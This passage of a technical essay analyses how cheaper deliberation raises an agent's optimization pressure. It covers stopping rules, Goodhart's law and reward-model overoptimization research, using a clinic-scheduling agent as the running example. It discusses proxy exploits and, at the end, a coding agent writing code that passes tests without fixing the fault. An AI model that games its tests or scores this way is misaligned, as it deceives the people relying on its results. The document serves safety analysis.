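| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 9.0 | 0.001 |

Each hundredfold fall in the cost per draw multiplies the number of draws by ten and adds 3.3 bits. The total cost of the search still falls by a factor of ten, so a manager who tracked only the total would think the agent was deliberating less.

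Each further fall in deliberation cost also gains the searcher less. The first hundredfold fall raises its net result by 0.18, and the second by only 0.018. An agent that optimizes U minus deliberation costs will still pursue the extra 0.018, because its objective doesn't penalize the added pressure.

Evenly spread scores are a fairly mild case because they have a maximum. The exponential distribution, which Kalayci and colleagues use as their worked example, has no maximum, and high scores become steadily rarer. If the average score is m, a draw that beats the threshold beats it by m on average, however high the threshold is. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore qm. Setting this equal to c gives q = c/m, so a hundredfold fall in c makes the acceptance rate a hundred times smaller and adds 6.6 bits.

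With an average score of 0.5, as in the even case, the three costs in the table now lead to 25, 2,500 and 250,000 draws, and to 4.6, 11.3 and 17.9 bits of pressure. The total cost of the search is 0.5 each time, because the number of draws rises in proportion as the cost per draw falls. The effect is stronger with thicker tails. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x², a hundredfold fall in the cost per draw adds 13.3 bits of pressure and raises the total cost a hundredfold.

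In other cases the pressure stops growing. If a program either passes or fails its tests, and one draft in eight passes, a satisficer that stops at the first passing draft exerts three bits of pressure. Making drafts easier to produce does not increase the pressure, since no draft can do better than pass.

### Higher stakes

The threshold depends on the cost of a draft relative to the value of a better plan. If every point becomes k times as valuable and drafts cost the same as before, the condition for the best threshold becomes

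E[max(z − R, 0)] = c/k

Multiplying the stakes by 100 therefore has the same effect as dividing the cost by 100. Kalayci and colleagues observe the same for language models and simplify their calculations by fixing the value of a fully acceptable answer at 1 and varying only the cost.

Suppose a health service plans to use the clinic agent's plan in 100 similar clinics. Drafting takes as much work as it did for one clinic, but each point of improvement now counts 100 times. The best threshold rises from 90 to 99, and the pressure from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. This makes economic sense, because bigger decisions deserve more thought. But any mistake in the score would now affect 100 clinics, and the agent is putting more pressure on that score. A careful designer might want to reduce the pressure when the stakes are high, or at least not increase it.

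### What each rule holds fixed

Other stopping rules respond differently. Simon's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, without anybody calculating an optimum. Suppose the clinic's agent raises its level slightly after any search that takes ten drafts or fewer, and lowers it slightly after any longer search. The level will settle at about 93, where one draft in fifteen is acceptable and about half of all searches take more than ten drafts.

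But "easy" could also mean cheap. If the agent raises its level whenever a search costs less than ten drafts cost now, a hundredfold fall in the price per draft allows it 1,000 drafts. The acceptance rate then falls to about one in 1,400, and the pressure rises by 6.6 bits, twice as much as under the optimal rule. An agent that isn't optimizing anything can therefore respond more strongly to cheaper computing than an optimizer would.

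The table below compares these rules with a quantilizer and with a fixed penalty on KL divergence, under which the agent maximizes its average score minus a weight times the pressure. Each figure is the change in pressure, in bits, for an agent that starts with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The fixed and cost-derived thresholds start at 90.

| Rule | Drafts cost a hundredth as much | Each point is worth 100 times as much | Every draft scores 10 points more | Scores spread twice as widely around the same average |
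|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Cost-derived threshold | +3.3 | +3.3 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Aspiration level, judged by number of drafts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aspiration level, judged by money spent | +6.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with fixed q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

When the threshold is derived from deliberation costs, a wider spread of scores increases the pressure on the stated objective because another draft is more likely to be a big improvement. Dean lists this as a prediction of the theory. A drafting program that generates more varied drafts therefore increases the pressure, as one with lower deliberation costs does.

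The KL penalty is sensitive to the scale of the scores. The zero in its third column holds only if the scoring program still reports points from 0 to 100. If the program reported money instead, and all the amounts grew a hundredfold while the penalty's weight stayed the same, the penalty would count for a hundredth as much and the pressure would rise by 6.6 bits. A designer who wants to hold the pressure constant should limit the KL divergence rather than penalize it.

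The designer chooses the fixed threshold, the quantilizer's q, the weight of the KL penalty and the standard for an easy search. Managers may be tempted to loosen one of these settings, but somebody has to make the change, and the clinic can require a record and a reason. A cost-derived threshold follows from facts about the world: the price of computing, the value of a shorter waiting list and, once the clinic has picked a drafting program, the spread of scores. It can rise because a computing supplier cuts its prices, without anyone at the clinic changing a setting.

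Ignoring deliberation costs has drawbacks too. If each draft took 8 points off the net score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would lose 80 points to drafting to get a plan that scores 95. One remedy is to combine the two kinds of threshold, letting the agent lower its threshold when each draft takes off more points but never raise it above 90. If each draft takes off half a point, this limit doesn't reduce the clinic's net score. If each takes off a hundredth of that, the agent nets about 95 with the limit and 99 without it. The limit can never reduce the net score by more than 5 points, because plans that pass at 90 score 95 on average and no plan scores more than 100.

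### Charging an agent for thinking

A designer could also make an agent mild by adding a charge to the real cost of deliberation. With a charge of 0.02 per draw on top of a real cost of 0.02, the agent's threshold is about 0.72. If the real cost fell to almost nothing, the threshold would rise only to 0.8.

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) studies charges of this kind. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so an objective can penalize that thinking. Kinniment's example is a slot machine that pays out on the best of the random numbers a player buys. It has the same solution as the search in the first table. If a number costs more than half the top prize, it isn't worth buying even one.

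The designer could set q, which fixes the pressure directly. Using a charge instead requires knowing the distribution of scores. To get q = 0.2, the total cost of a draw must be 0.02 if scores are evenly spread but 0.1 if they are exponential with the same average. However, a charge might give a more stable agent because, as Kinniment points out, such an agent is still an ordinary maximizer of expected utility and has no special decision rule to abandon.

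The agent gains by avoiding the charge, as it would with any deliberation cost. Kinniment replies that even a badly designed charge might partly prevent this. The agent first has to find a way around the charge, and while the charge still applies, the agent stops at the first option that is good enough. If many harmless options are good enough, it will probably take one of those.

This protection can also collapse. Suppose one draft in 10,000 offers a way to produce drafts with a hundredth of the resources, and all such drafts score well enough to pass. An agent that starts with q = 0.2 will pick one about once in 2,000 choices. Its q then falls to 0.02, so it will pick the next after about 200 choices, and the one after that after about 20. Kinniment warns that feedback of this kind could cause sudden shifts from satisficing to maximizing, and doesn't expect a straightforward version of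 the proposal to produce stable mildness.

A penalty on computing may change what the agent does as well as how long it thinks. The computing an agent uses to choose a plan is hard to separate from the computing it uses to carry the plan out, so a practical penalty would probably cover both. The clinic's agent might then reject a good plan because it involves running a scheduling program every day. The agent could also switch itself off once the penalty for more work outweighs the benefit, which would be welcome after it had finished the job but not if the job merely looked hard.

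Linda Linsefors proposed charging for time instead in 2019. Her agent has a bounded objective, U, and chooses both a plan and the time T at which somebody scores the result. It maximizes

U(T) − λT

where λ is the charge per unit of time. If U runs from 0 to 100 and the charge is 2 points a day, the agent will never choose to work for more than 50 days. The charge is for real time, not computing steps, so the agent can't escape it by giving the work to a contractor.

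But an agent in a hurry may do harm to save time. Ordering a part from a factory takes weeks, and threatening the factory might be quicker. The agent also still searches for the best combination of plan and time, and nothing in the formula keeps that search small.

When the charge is for time, the charge per draft also falls as computers get faster. If the clinic's agent writes four drafts a day, a charge of 2 points a day is half a point per draft, and the best threshold is 90. If it writes 400 drafts a day, the charge per draft is 0.005 points, and the best threshold is 99. To keep the pressure constant, the designer would have to raise λ each time the agent got faster.

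### Stopping rules for language models

Researchers who apply cost-derived thresholds to language models mostly start from the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman posed in 1979. Each box contains an unknown prize and costs something to open, and the chooser keeps the best prize found. Sampling answers from one model is like opening identical boxes, so the best rule is the same as the car buyer's.

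Kalayci and colleagues tested this approach with a cost per answer between 0.0002 and 0.002 of the value of a fully acceptable answer. Their sampler's profit (value minus cost) nearly always matched or beat the profit from the best fixed number of answers. When they gave best-of-N the same average number of answers, the sampler won more than 54 percent of comparisons at most of the costs tested, and its advantage was greatest when the cost per answer was low.

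The saving of 15 to 35 percent mentioned earlier came from a version in which the user sets the target quality and no cost is needed. The saving was larger for stricter targets. The paper recommends this version when people know what is good enough but can't easily say what a further improvement is worth. A designer can therefore keep much of the economic benefit of stopping early without letting costs determine the threshold.

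Even the cost-derived version has a limit on its pressure, though its designers chose that limit for other reasons. It treats every answer in the top 1 percent of rewards as fully acceptable, so a better answer within that group adds no value. If the sampler estimates the top 1 percent correctly, the pressure cannot exceed 6.6 bits, however easy answers become to generate.

Having to learn the distribution of rewards tends to have the opposite effect. The sampler stops only when its best answer beats a cautiously high estimate of the optimal threshold. This prevents it from missing good answers because of a few unlucky samples, but also makes it search more than it would if it knew the distribution. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) also uses optimistic estimates, for an agent that learns which of several models to consult.

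With several models, the boxes differ, so *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) applies Weitzman's general rule, which gives each box its own reservation price, calculated like the car buyer's threshold. The chooser opens boxes in order from the highest reservation price to the lowest and stops when her best score exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

Suppose the clinic can ask each of two models for one plan. The small model's price is 0.4 points, and its plans' scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 80. The large model's price is 8 points, and its plans' scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. The reservation price is 72 for the small model and 60 for the large one, so the agent asks the small model first and stops if the plan scores at least 60. If the large model's price falls to 0.5 points, its reservation price rises to 90, and the agent asks it first.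 The lower price changes both where the plans come from and how selective the agent is, so a safety record for the small model's plans may no longer be much use.

### How fast deliberation is getting cheaper

AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The research institute Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other levels of performance on six benchmarks, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch was less sure that they would last.

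But a satisficer pays for complete drafts, and newer models often use many more tokens per draft. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks. They found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute their lower figures to counting the extra tokens, leaving out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and including many more models.

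In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower fall in prices, even per token. Zhu's price index covers models of all kinds, not just the cheapest at each level, and adjusts for capability. The index fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent, but did not fall during the first seven months of 2026. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell about 37 percent a year.

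The disagreement is greatest for completed tasks. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and Epoch AI's newsletter gave the same rate in September 2026. Zhu's own data don't establish that the cost per task has fallen, but they can't refute the estimate either. They cover only 14 of the 87 relevant models, and Zhu assumes that each model used as many tokens in earlier months as in the summer of 2026.

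The next table applies each estimate to the clinic's agent for a year, starting from a threshold of 90. It assumes that computing is the only cost of a draft and that this cost falls at the stated rate.

| Estimate | What it prices | Price after a year | Threshold after a year | Pressure added, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level in science | Tokens | 1/40 | 98.4 | 2.7 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Completed tasks | 1/13 | 97.2 | 1.9 |
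| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs | 1/5 to 1/10 | 95.5 to 96.8 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for capability | 3/5 | 92.3 | 0.4 |

With exponential scores, the added pressure would be twice as great. If the cost of deliberation falls 13-fold a year, a hundredfold drop takes less than two years, while at Zhu's rate it takes about nine. So the designer of a cost-derived threshold can't predict even roughly how selective the agent will be in a few years.

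The price of a draft also depends on which model the clinic buys. If it keeps the same model, the price may hardly change, since Zhu finds that the list prices of existing models fell only about 7 percent a year. If it always buys the most advanced model, its drafts may become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning. With the same distribution of scores, a year of such increases would lower the clinic's best threshold from 90 to between 83 and 58. Pressure on the stated objective wouldn't necessarily fall too, because a model that reasons for longer may consider and reject many ideas within a single draft.

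Stakes may rise along with costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, accepts that the cost per task has risen sharply but attributes this to models taking on longer tasks. It estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models can complete about half the time, they cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would, and that this ratio hasn't increased. If a perfect result is worth what the person would have charged, and scores are evenly spread, an agent that pays 3 percent per attempt should accept the first result that scores at least about 75 percent of the maximum, which takes about four attempts on average. This threshold won't change as long as cost and value grow in proportion, whatever happens to the price of a token.

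Some deliberation costs may not fall as computing gets cheaper. Suppose someone at the clinic has to read every draft, and the time spent on each is worth a tenth of a point. Even if computing were free, the best threshold would be no higher than about 95.5, and the pressure no more than 4.5 bits. The clinic would lose this limit if it had a program read the drafts instead.

Prices also fall unevenly. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, mainly because new models entered the market. A cost-derived threshold would jump when the clinic switched to one of these models. The clinic's record of harmless plans would have come from the old model, so the pressure on the stated objective would rise when the clinic knew least about the plans it was selecting from.

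## How much harm a given amount of pressure does

Pressure on the stated objective, U, is worth limiting only if it damages the intended objective, V. The same amount of pressure can improve V, leave it unchanged or ruin it, depending on which options score high on U.

### One exploit in a thousand

In this example, the clinic's scores run from 0 to 1, and a share ε = 0.001 of all drafts are again exploits. An exploit has U = 1 and V = −10, so it does ten times as much harm as a perfect plan does good. The scoring program rates every other draft correctly (V = U), and these drafts' scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

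An agent that is optimal over the whole decision problem sets its threshold, R, where the expected gain from one more draft equals the deliberation cost, c. Let s = 1 − R. An exploit always beats the threshold by s. An ordinary draft beats it with probability s, and by s/2 on average. So

εs + (1 − ε)s²/2 = c

The acceptance rate is q = ε + (1 − ε)s. Multiplying the equation by 2(1 − ε) and adding ε² to both sides turns the left side into q², which gives

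q = √(ε² + 2(1 − ε)c)

Every exploit passes, so the agent accepts an exploit with probability ε/q. The table shows how pressure grows by applying these formulas to the three costs used earlier. Expected V is the expected value of the chosen plan before subtracting drafting costs.

| Cost of a draft | Acceptance rate | Pressure in bits | Chance of an exploit | Agent's net score | Expected V | Expected V with the threshold fixed at 0.8 |
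|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 2.3 | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.0002 | 2% | 5.6 | 5% | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 0.000002 | 0.2% | 8.8 | 45% | 0.999 | −3.9 | 0.85 |

Each time the drafting cost falls, the agent does better by its own measure and the clinic does worse. At the middle cost, the agent's plans are already worse on average than first drafts accepted without checking the score, which have an expected V of 0.49. At the lowest cost, the threshold is so close to 1 that ordinary drafts above it are hardly more common than exploits.

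With the threshold fixed at 0.8, the chance of an exploit stays at 0.5 percent whatever the drafting cost. But at the two lower costs, the agent's net score is about 0.90, compared with 0.98 and 0.999 at the optimal thresholds.

Too little pressure can also lower expected V. A threshold of 0.5 would cut the chance of an exploit to 0.2 percent, but expected V would fall to 0.73 because the agent would accept many mediocre plans. Expected V is highest, at 0.853, when the threshold is about 0.85. The agent would choose that same threshold if each draft cost 0.011. This equals the average hidden loss per draft, since one draft in a thousand is an exploit and the score overstates its value by 11. As in the earlier calculation of the best q, the hidden loss acts like a drafting cost.

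The harm also depends on how bad the exploits are, which can't be inferred from the amount of pressure. At 5.6 bits, expected V is 0.44 with these exploits. It would be 0.94 if the exploits were useless (V = 0) and about −49 if they were much worse (V = −1,000). The agent would see the same scores and choose the same plans in all three cases.

### The tail of the error

Most scoring programs make errors of many sizes, rather than scoring every plan correctly except for a few exploits. Suppose each plan's score U is its true value V plus an independent error X, and V is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome then depends on how common very large errors are.

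The next table shows the average V of the plans a satisficer accepts under three error distributions. Normal errors follow a bell curve, so very large ones are extremely rare. With exponential errors, the chance of an error larger than x falls by the same factor each time x increases by a fixed amount. With power-law errors, that chance falls only in proportion to 1/x³. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 0.087, so the correlation between U and V is 0.96 in every column.

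| Share of drafts accepted | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

When the satisficer accepts one draft in ten, the kind of error hardly matters. When it is more selective, further gains shrink but continue under normal errors, stop under exponential errors, and reverse under power-law errors. As selectivity keeps increasing, the last column falls towards 0.5, the average for a plan picked at random.

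For example, when the threshold is 2, a perfect plan needs an error of at least 1 to pass, and a worthless plan needs an error of at least 2. If the errors follow a power law, the perfect plan is eight times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 11, the required errors are 10 and 11, and the perfect plan is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, so passing is mostly luck. With exponential errors, the perfect plan's advantage stays the same as the threshold rises, and with normal errors it grows.

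El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. For thick-tailed errors they suggest a rough limit on selection. Selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share the clinic could select within this limit is about the top half of its drafts. Selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious for the power-law column, where it would stop at 30 percent although the average V peaks at about 8 percent.

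In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about choosing at random among options above a threshold, which they mention could describe a satisficer. Both theorems assume that errors are independent of V. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V of accepted options returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the errors' tail is thin enough and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

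Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors have thin tails and average zero at every level of V, but selecting for high scores still fails. V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad plans, but for middling plans it includes errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is then much more likely to come from a middling plan with a large positive error than from a plan whose V is 6. As the threshold rises, the average V of accepted plans falls back to the base average.

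The average V of the selected plans can fall further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst plans have the thickest tail of errors, and the average falls without limit. The clinic's exploits are a simple example of the same danger, since the scoring program makes all of its errors on the worst plans.

### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer could try to make U safe to maximize by describing V in more detail. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a lower bound on the information this would take for objectives that score outcomes. They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best result a policy can achieve if it is chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there,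 which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of skilfully maximizing an arbitrary score. They expect this to be far worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want. A catastrophe is an average result below a safety level set between the two baselines.

Their first theorem states that an agent can reach the safety level only if the proxy contains at least D/a bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety level moves further above the second baseline. The theorem has several assumptions:

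- The designer cares only about outcomes and fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.
- What the designer wants is independent of what the agent can achieve.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

Suppose the safety level is 0.5, the second baseline (plus half its standard deviation, which the theorem adds) is 0.01, and the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for an agent that runs a company's software, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But D reaches terabytes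 only if safe outcomes are almost inconceivably rare among arbitrary ones.

Under the last assumption, the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. The clinic could learn that striking off 40 patients is bad and still have no idea about striking off 41. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with identical rewards, so that the agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The paper argues that the required information could still be enormous, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But real wishes also have patterns across groups, such as that patients should get treated. The theorems therefore show how hard it is to specify wishes with little structure, but leave open how much structure would be enough.

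A third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, concerns limited pressure. The agent chooses a distribution of policies, P, that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy score) − KL(P‖P₀)

where P₀ picks at random among the best uninformed policies and λ sets the pressure. As long as some of those policies may really be better than others, then for any limit on information, however small, there is some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero that beat the uninformed baseline.

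The theorem doesn't show whether a given proxy has a safe level of pressure, how high that level would be, or whether the improvement would be worth having. The baseline is also very low for a clinic whose first drafts are already competent plans.

A little pressure improves the average V if U and V are positively correlated under P₀, because when λ is close to zero, raising it changes the average V at a rate equal to their covariance. In the clinic's example, they are positively correlated across all drafts, including exploits. The covariance does not show where the improvement stops.

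### Finding the peak in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of where optimizing a proxy stops helping. The researchers used language models from the GPT-3 series, which are now several generations old. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and checked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored them.

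As pressure increased, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain over the starting point followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could bear more pressure. The size of the model that wrote the answers made almost no difference to where the peak came.

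The decline is slow for best-of-n. By the formula, a proxy that works best with 60 answers would lose its whole gain only at about 700,000 answers. Harm from the clinic's exploits grows much faster, because each extra bit of pressure nearly doubles the chance of choosing one until they make up a large share of the accepted plans. An average over ordinary prompts can also miss rare disasters, so the experiment is better evidence about widespread, moderate errors than about exploits like the clinic's.

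Thick tails probably don't explain the decline. When Kwa and colleagues used a reward model to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for answers with extreme scores found none that could raise the average score much at low KL divergence. If the errors had been thin-tailed and independent of V, V should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies depended on V, so that the answers the proxies overrated most tended to be bad. But they didn't test those proxies and couldn't search every possible answer.

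Later work found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a formula from the 2022 paper also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the large reward model. Researchers know less about how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the 2022 experiments varied this amount but did not yield an explicit law for its effect.

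Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They generated true rewards at random and mixed them with other random rewards to make proxies of varying accuracy. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward peaked and then dropped as pressure increased. It didn't drop in the rest, so maximizing a flawed proxy is often harmless, at least when the flaws are random.

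They also derived a rule for stopping before the drop. Each round of optimization changes the agent's behaviour and raises the proxy reward, and the agent should stop when the gain per unit of change falls below a limit proportional to sin θ. Here θ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward, and an angle of zero means that both rank all policies identically. The economist's searcher also stops when the next gain is too small, but she compares it with the cost of looking. The limit in this rule depends on how far the designer thinks the proxy might be from the true reward, so cheaper computing doesn't change it.

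The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it guards against a drop in every possible true reward within the angle θ, and most of these would have kept rising. It also needs a correct value of θ. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the designer sets θ too low, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

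School mathematics problems are a cleaner test than a second reward model because their answers are right or wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-n on one set of them, GSM8K. As pressure increased with the number of sampled answers, the share of correct choices rose and then fell. The paper's alternative trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor, because the answer is probably unusual. With this correction, accuracy on the same problems kept improving as the number of samples grew.

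### Where KL divergence misleads

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain or do the same damage. A model's behaviour can change in ways unrelated to the score, which increases KL divergence without increasing selection. They concluded that KL divergence is useful for tracking a single method but not for comparing different ones. The methods looked much more alike when compared by how much each had raised the proxy's score.

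A large KL divergence can also be harmless. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training on an ordinary proxy with training on a deliberately pessimistic one. Without a KL penalty, both led to a high KL divergence, but the results were poor with the ordinary proxy and good with the pessimistic one. A KL penalty would have ruled out those good results.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have a heavy tail, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. These policies almost always behave normally but very occasionally choose something with an enormous score.

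Suppose the lowest possible score is 1, and the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. The average score is then 1.5. The table shows three ways to raise the average to about 16.5. It also shows the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (P(x)/B(x) − 1)² over the base distribution B.

| Policy | KL divergence in nats | Chi-squared divergence | Most that any option's chance can multiply |
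|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer that stops at 11 | 7.2 | 665 | 1,331 |
| Choose scores above 1,000 one time in 100, otherwise behave normally | 0.15 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Choose scores above 1 million one time in 100,000, otherwise behave normally | 0.0003 | 50 million | 10 trillion |

The last policy is almost identical to the base distribution as measured by KL divergence. But if scores above a million come from disastrous plans, the policy makes disasters ten trillion times as likely. Chi-squared divergence gives a much better warning because it grows with the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base distribution's, rather than with the logarithm of that ratio. The largest ratio, which Taylor's bound uses, also gives a much better warning.

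When a satisficer draws independently, a low KL divergence cannot mask a large ratio in this way, because the divergence is always the logarithm of the largest ratio, 1/q. But a logarithmic measure can understate how much the risk grows. When the clinic's deliberation cost fell from 0.02 to 0.0002, the pressure slightly more than doubled, from 2.3 to 5.6 bits, while the chance of an exploit rose tenfold. Chi-squared divergence rose about twelvefold, from 2 to 24.5.

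*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a more general reason to prefer chi-squared divergence. Its value determines how well a reward model's accuracy on the base distribution carries over to another policy. A standard inequality shows how this works. Let e be the typical gap between U and V among ordinary drafts, calculated as a root mean square. After selection, the average gap is at most

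e × √(1 + 2χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For a satisficer this is e/√q. Accepting one draft in 100 can therefore multiply the typical error by 10 at most. There is no such guarantee for KL divergence, as the policies in the table show.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) turns a chi-squared penalty into a way of choosing answers. The method never chooses an answer that scores below a cutoff, λ. Above the cutoff, it multiplies an answer's base probability by (U − λ)/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so

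E[max(U − λ, 0)] = β

This is the economist's equation for the optimal threshold, with the penalty's weight, β, in place of the deliberation cost. If scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, the same as for a searcher whose deliberation cost is 0.02 per draw. β stays at the value the designer set even as cheaper computing lowers the deliberation cost.

The method is slightly less mild than a satisficer with the same threshold, because it favours higher scores among the answers it accepts. It would choose one of the clinic's exploits about 1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the satisficer, but its average score would be 0.93 instead of 0.90. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the method as too conservative, because it can reject answers that are unusual but better. A chi-squared penalty applies to any departure from the base distribution,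 so it can't distinguish a brilliant plan from an exploit if both are equally rare and score equally well.

### What the clinic would have to measure

For a satisficer that draws independently, the clinic needs to know the average V of drafts at each level of U. Raising the threshold slightly removes the plans that score just above it. This helps if those plans are worse than the average remaining plan, and does harm if they are better. At the best threshold, they are as good as the average remaining plan. In the example with exploits, plans that score 0.853 are worth 0.853, which is also the average V of all plans above that score.

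The correlation between U and V across ordinary drafts is a poor substitute, because a sample of 500 drafts has about a 60 percent chance of containing no exploits, which would make the scoring program appear perfect. The clinic would have to assess about 3,000 ordinary drafts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one exploit.

People can find exploits with far fewer assessments if they assess only plans that pass. At a threshold of 0.98, one accepted plan in twenty is an exploit, so assessing sixty gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The agent still has to write about 3,000 drafts to produce sixty that pass, but people don't have to examine the rest. They do have to judge V independently of the scoring program, through expert review or small trials, before the agent carries out the plans on a large scale.

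If the clinic checked sixty accepted plans and all were good, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one accepted plan in twenty is an exploit, but it would not have proved that the threshold is safe. If an exploit could do a thousand times as much harm as a good plan does good, the clinic would need much stronger evidence. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model that writes the drafts or the program that scores them.

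The designer needs measurements of V whichever method they use to choose the limit. HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, is one such method. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper bound on the proxy's error, which they suggest estimating from expert judgments or from the process that produced the proxy.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that such AI should therefore have a principled limit on optimization. They are right if the designer has only U to go by, since the same scores can come with harmless or disastrous exploits. The experiments show that designers can sometimes find the peak for a narrow task whose results people can check. Finding it is harder for a system that does many kinds of work, because each kind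 may have its own exploits and peak.

A measurement at one threshold also gives little evidence about higher thresholds. If the clinic assessed sixty plans accepted at 0.9, only six or seven of them would have scored above 0.99. Those six or seven could easily all be good even though one plan in eleven at that level is an exploit.

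## When the cheapest acceptable answer is the wrong one

The clinic's exploits have so far been rare, so an agent was likely to find one only after a long search. But an exploit can be easier to produce than an honest answer. An agent that keeps its deliberation costs down may then try the exploit first and stop searching if it passes.

Suppose the clinic asks a coding agent to repair a fault in its booking program and accepts any repair that passes a set of automatic tests. A repair scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The agent can find and fix the fault, which costs 0.2 and passes half the time. Or it can write an exploit, code meant to pass the tests without fixing the fault, which costs 0.02 and passes 95 percent of the time.

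### Weitzman's rule for options that differ

The agent's two options differ in both cost and chance of success, so Weitzman's rule for the Pandora's box problem applies. Each option's reservation price, or index, σ, solves

E[max(x − σ, 0)] = c

where x is the option's score and c is the cost of trying it. The agent starts with the option that has the highest index.

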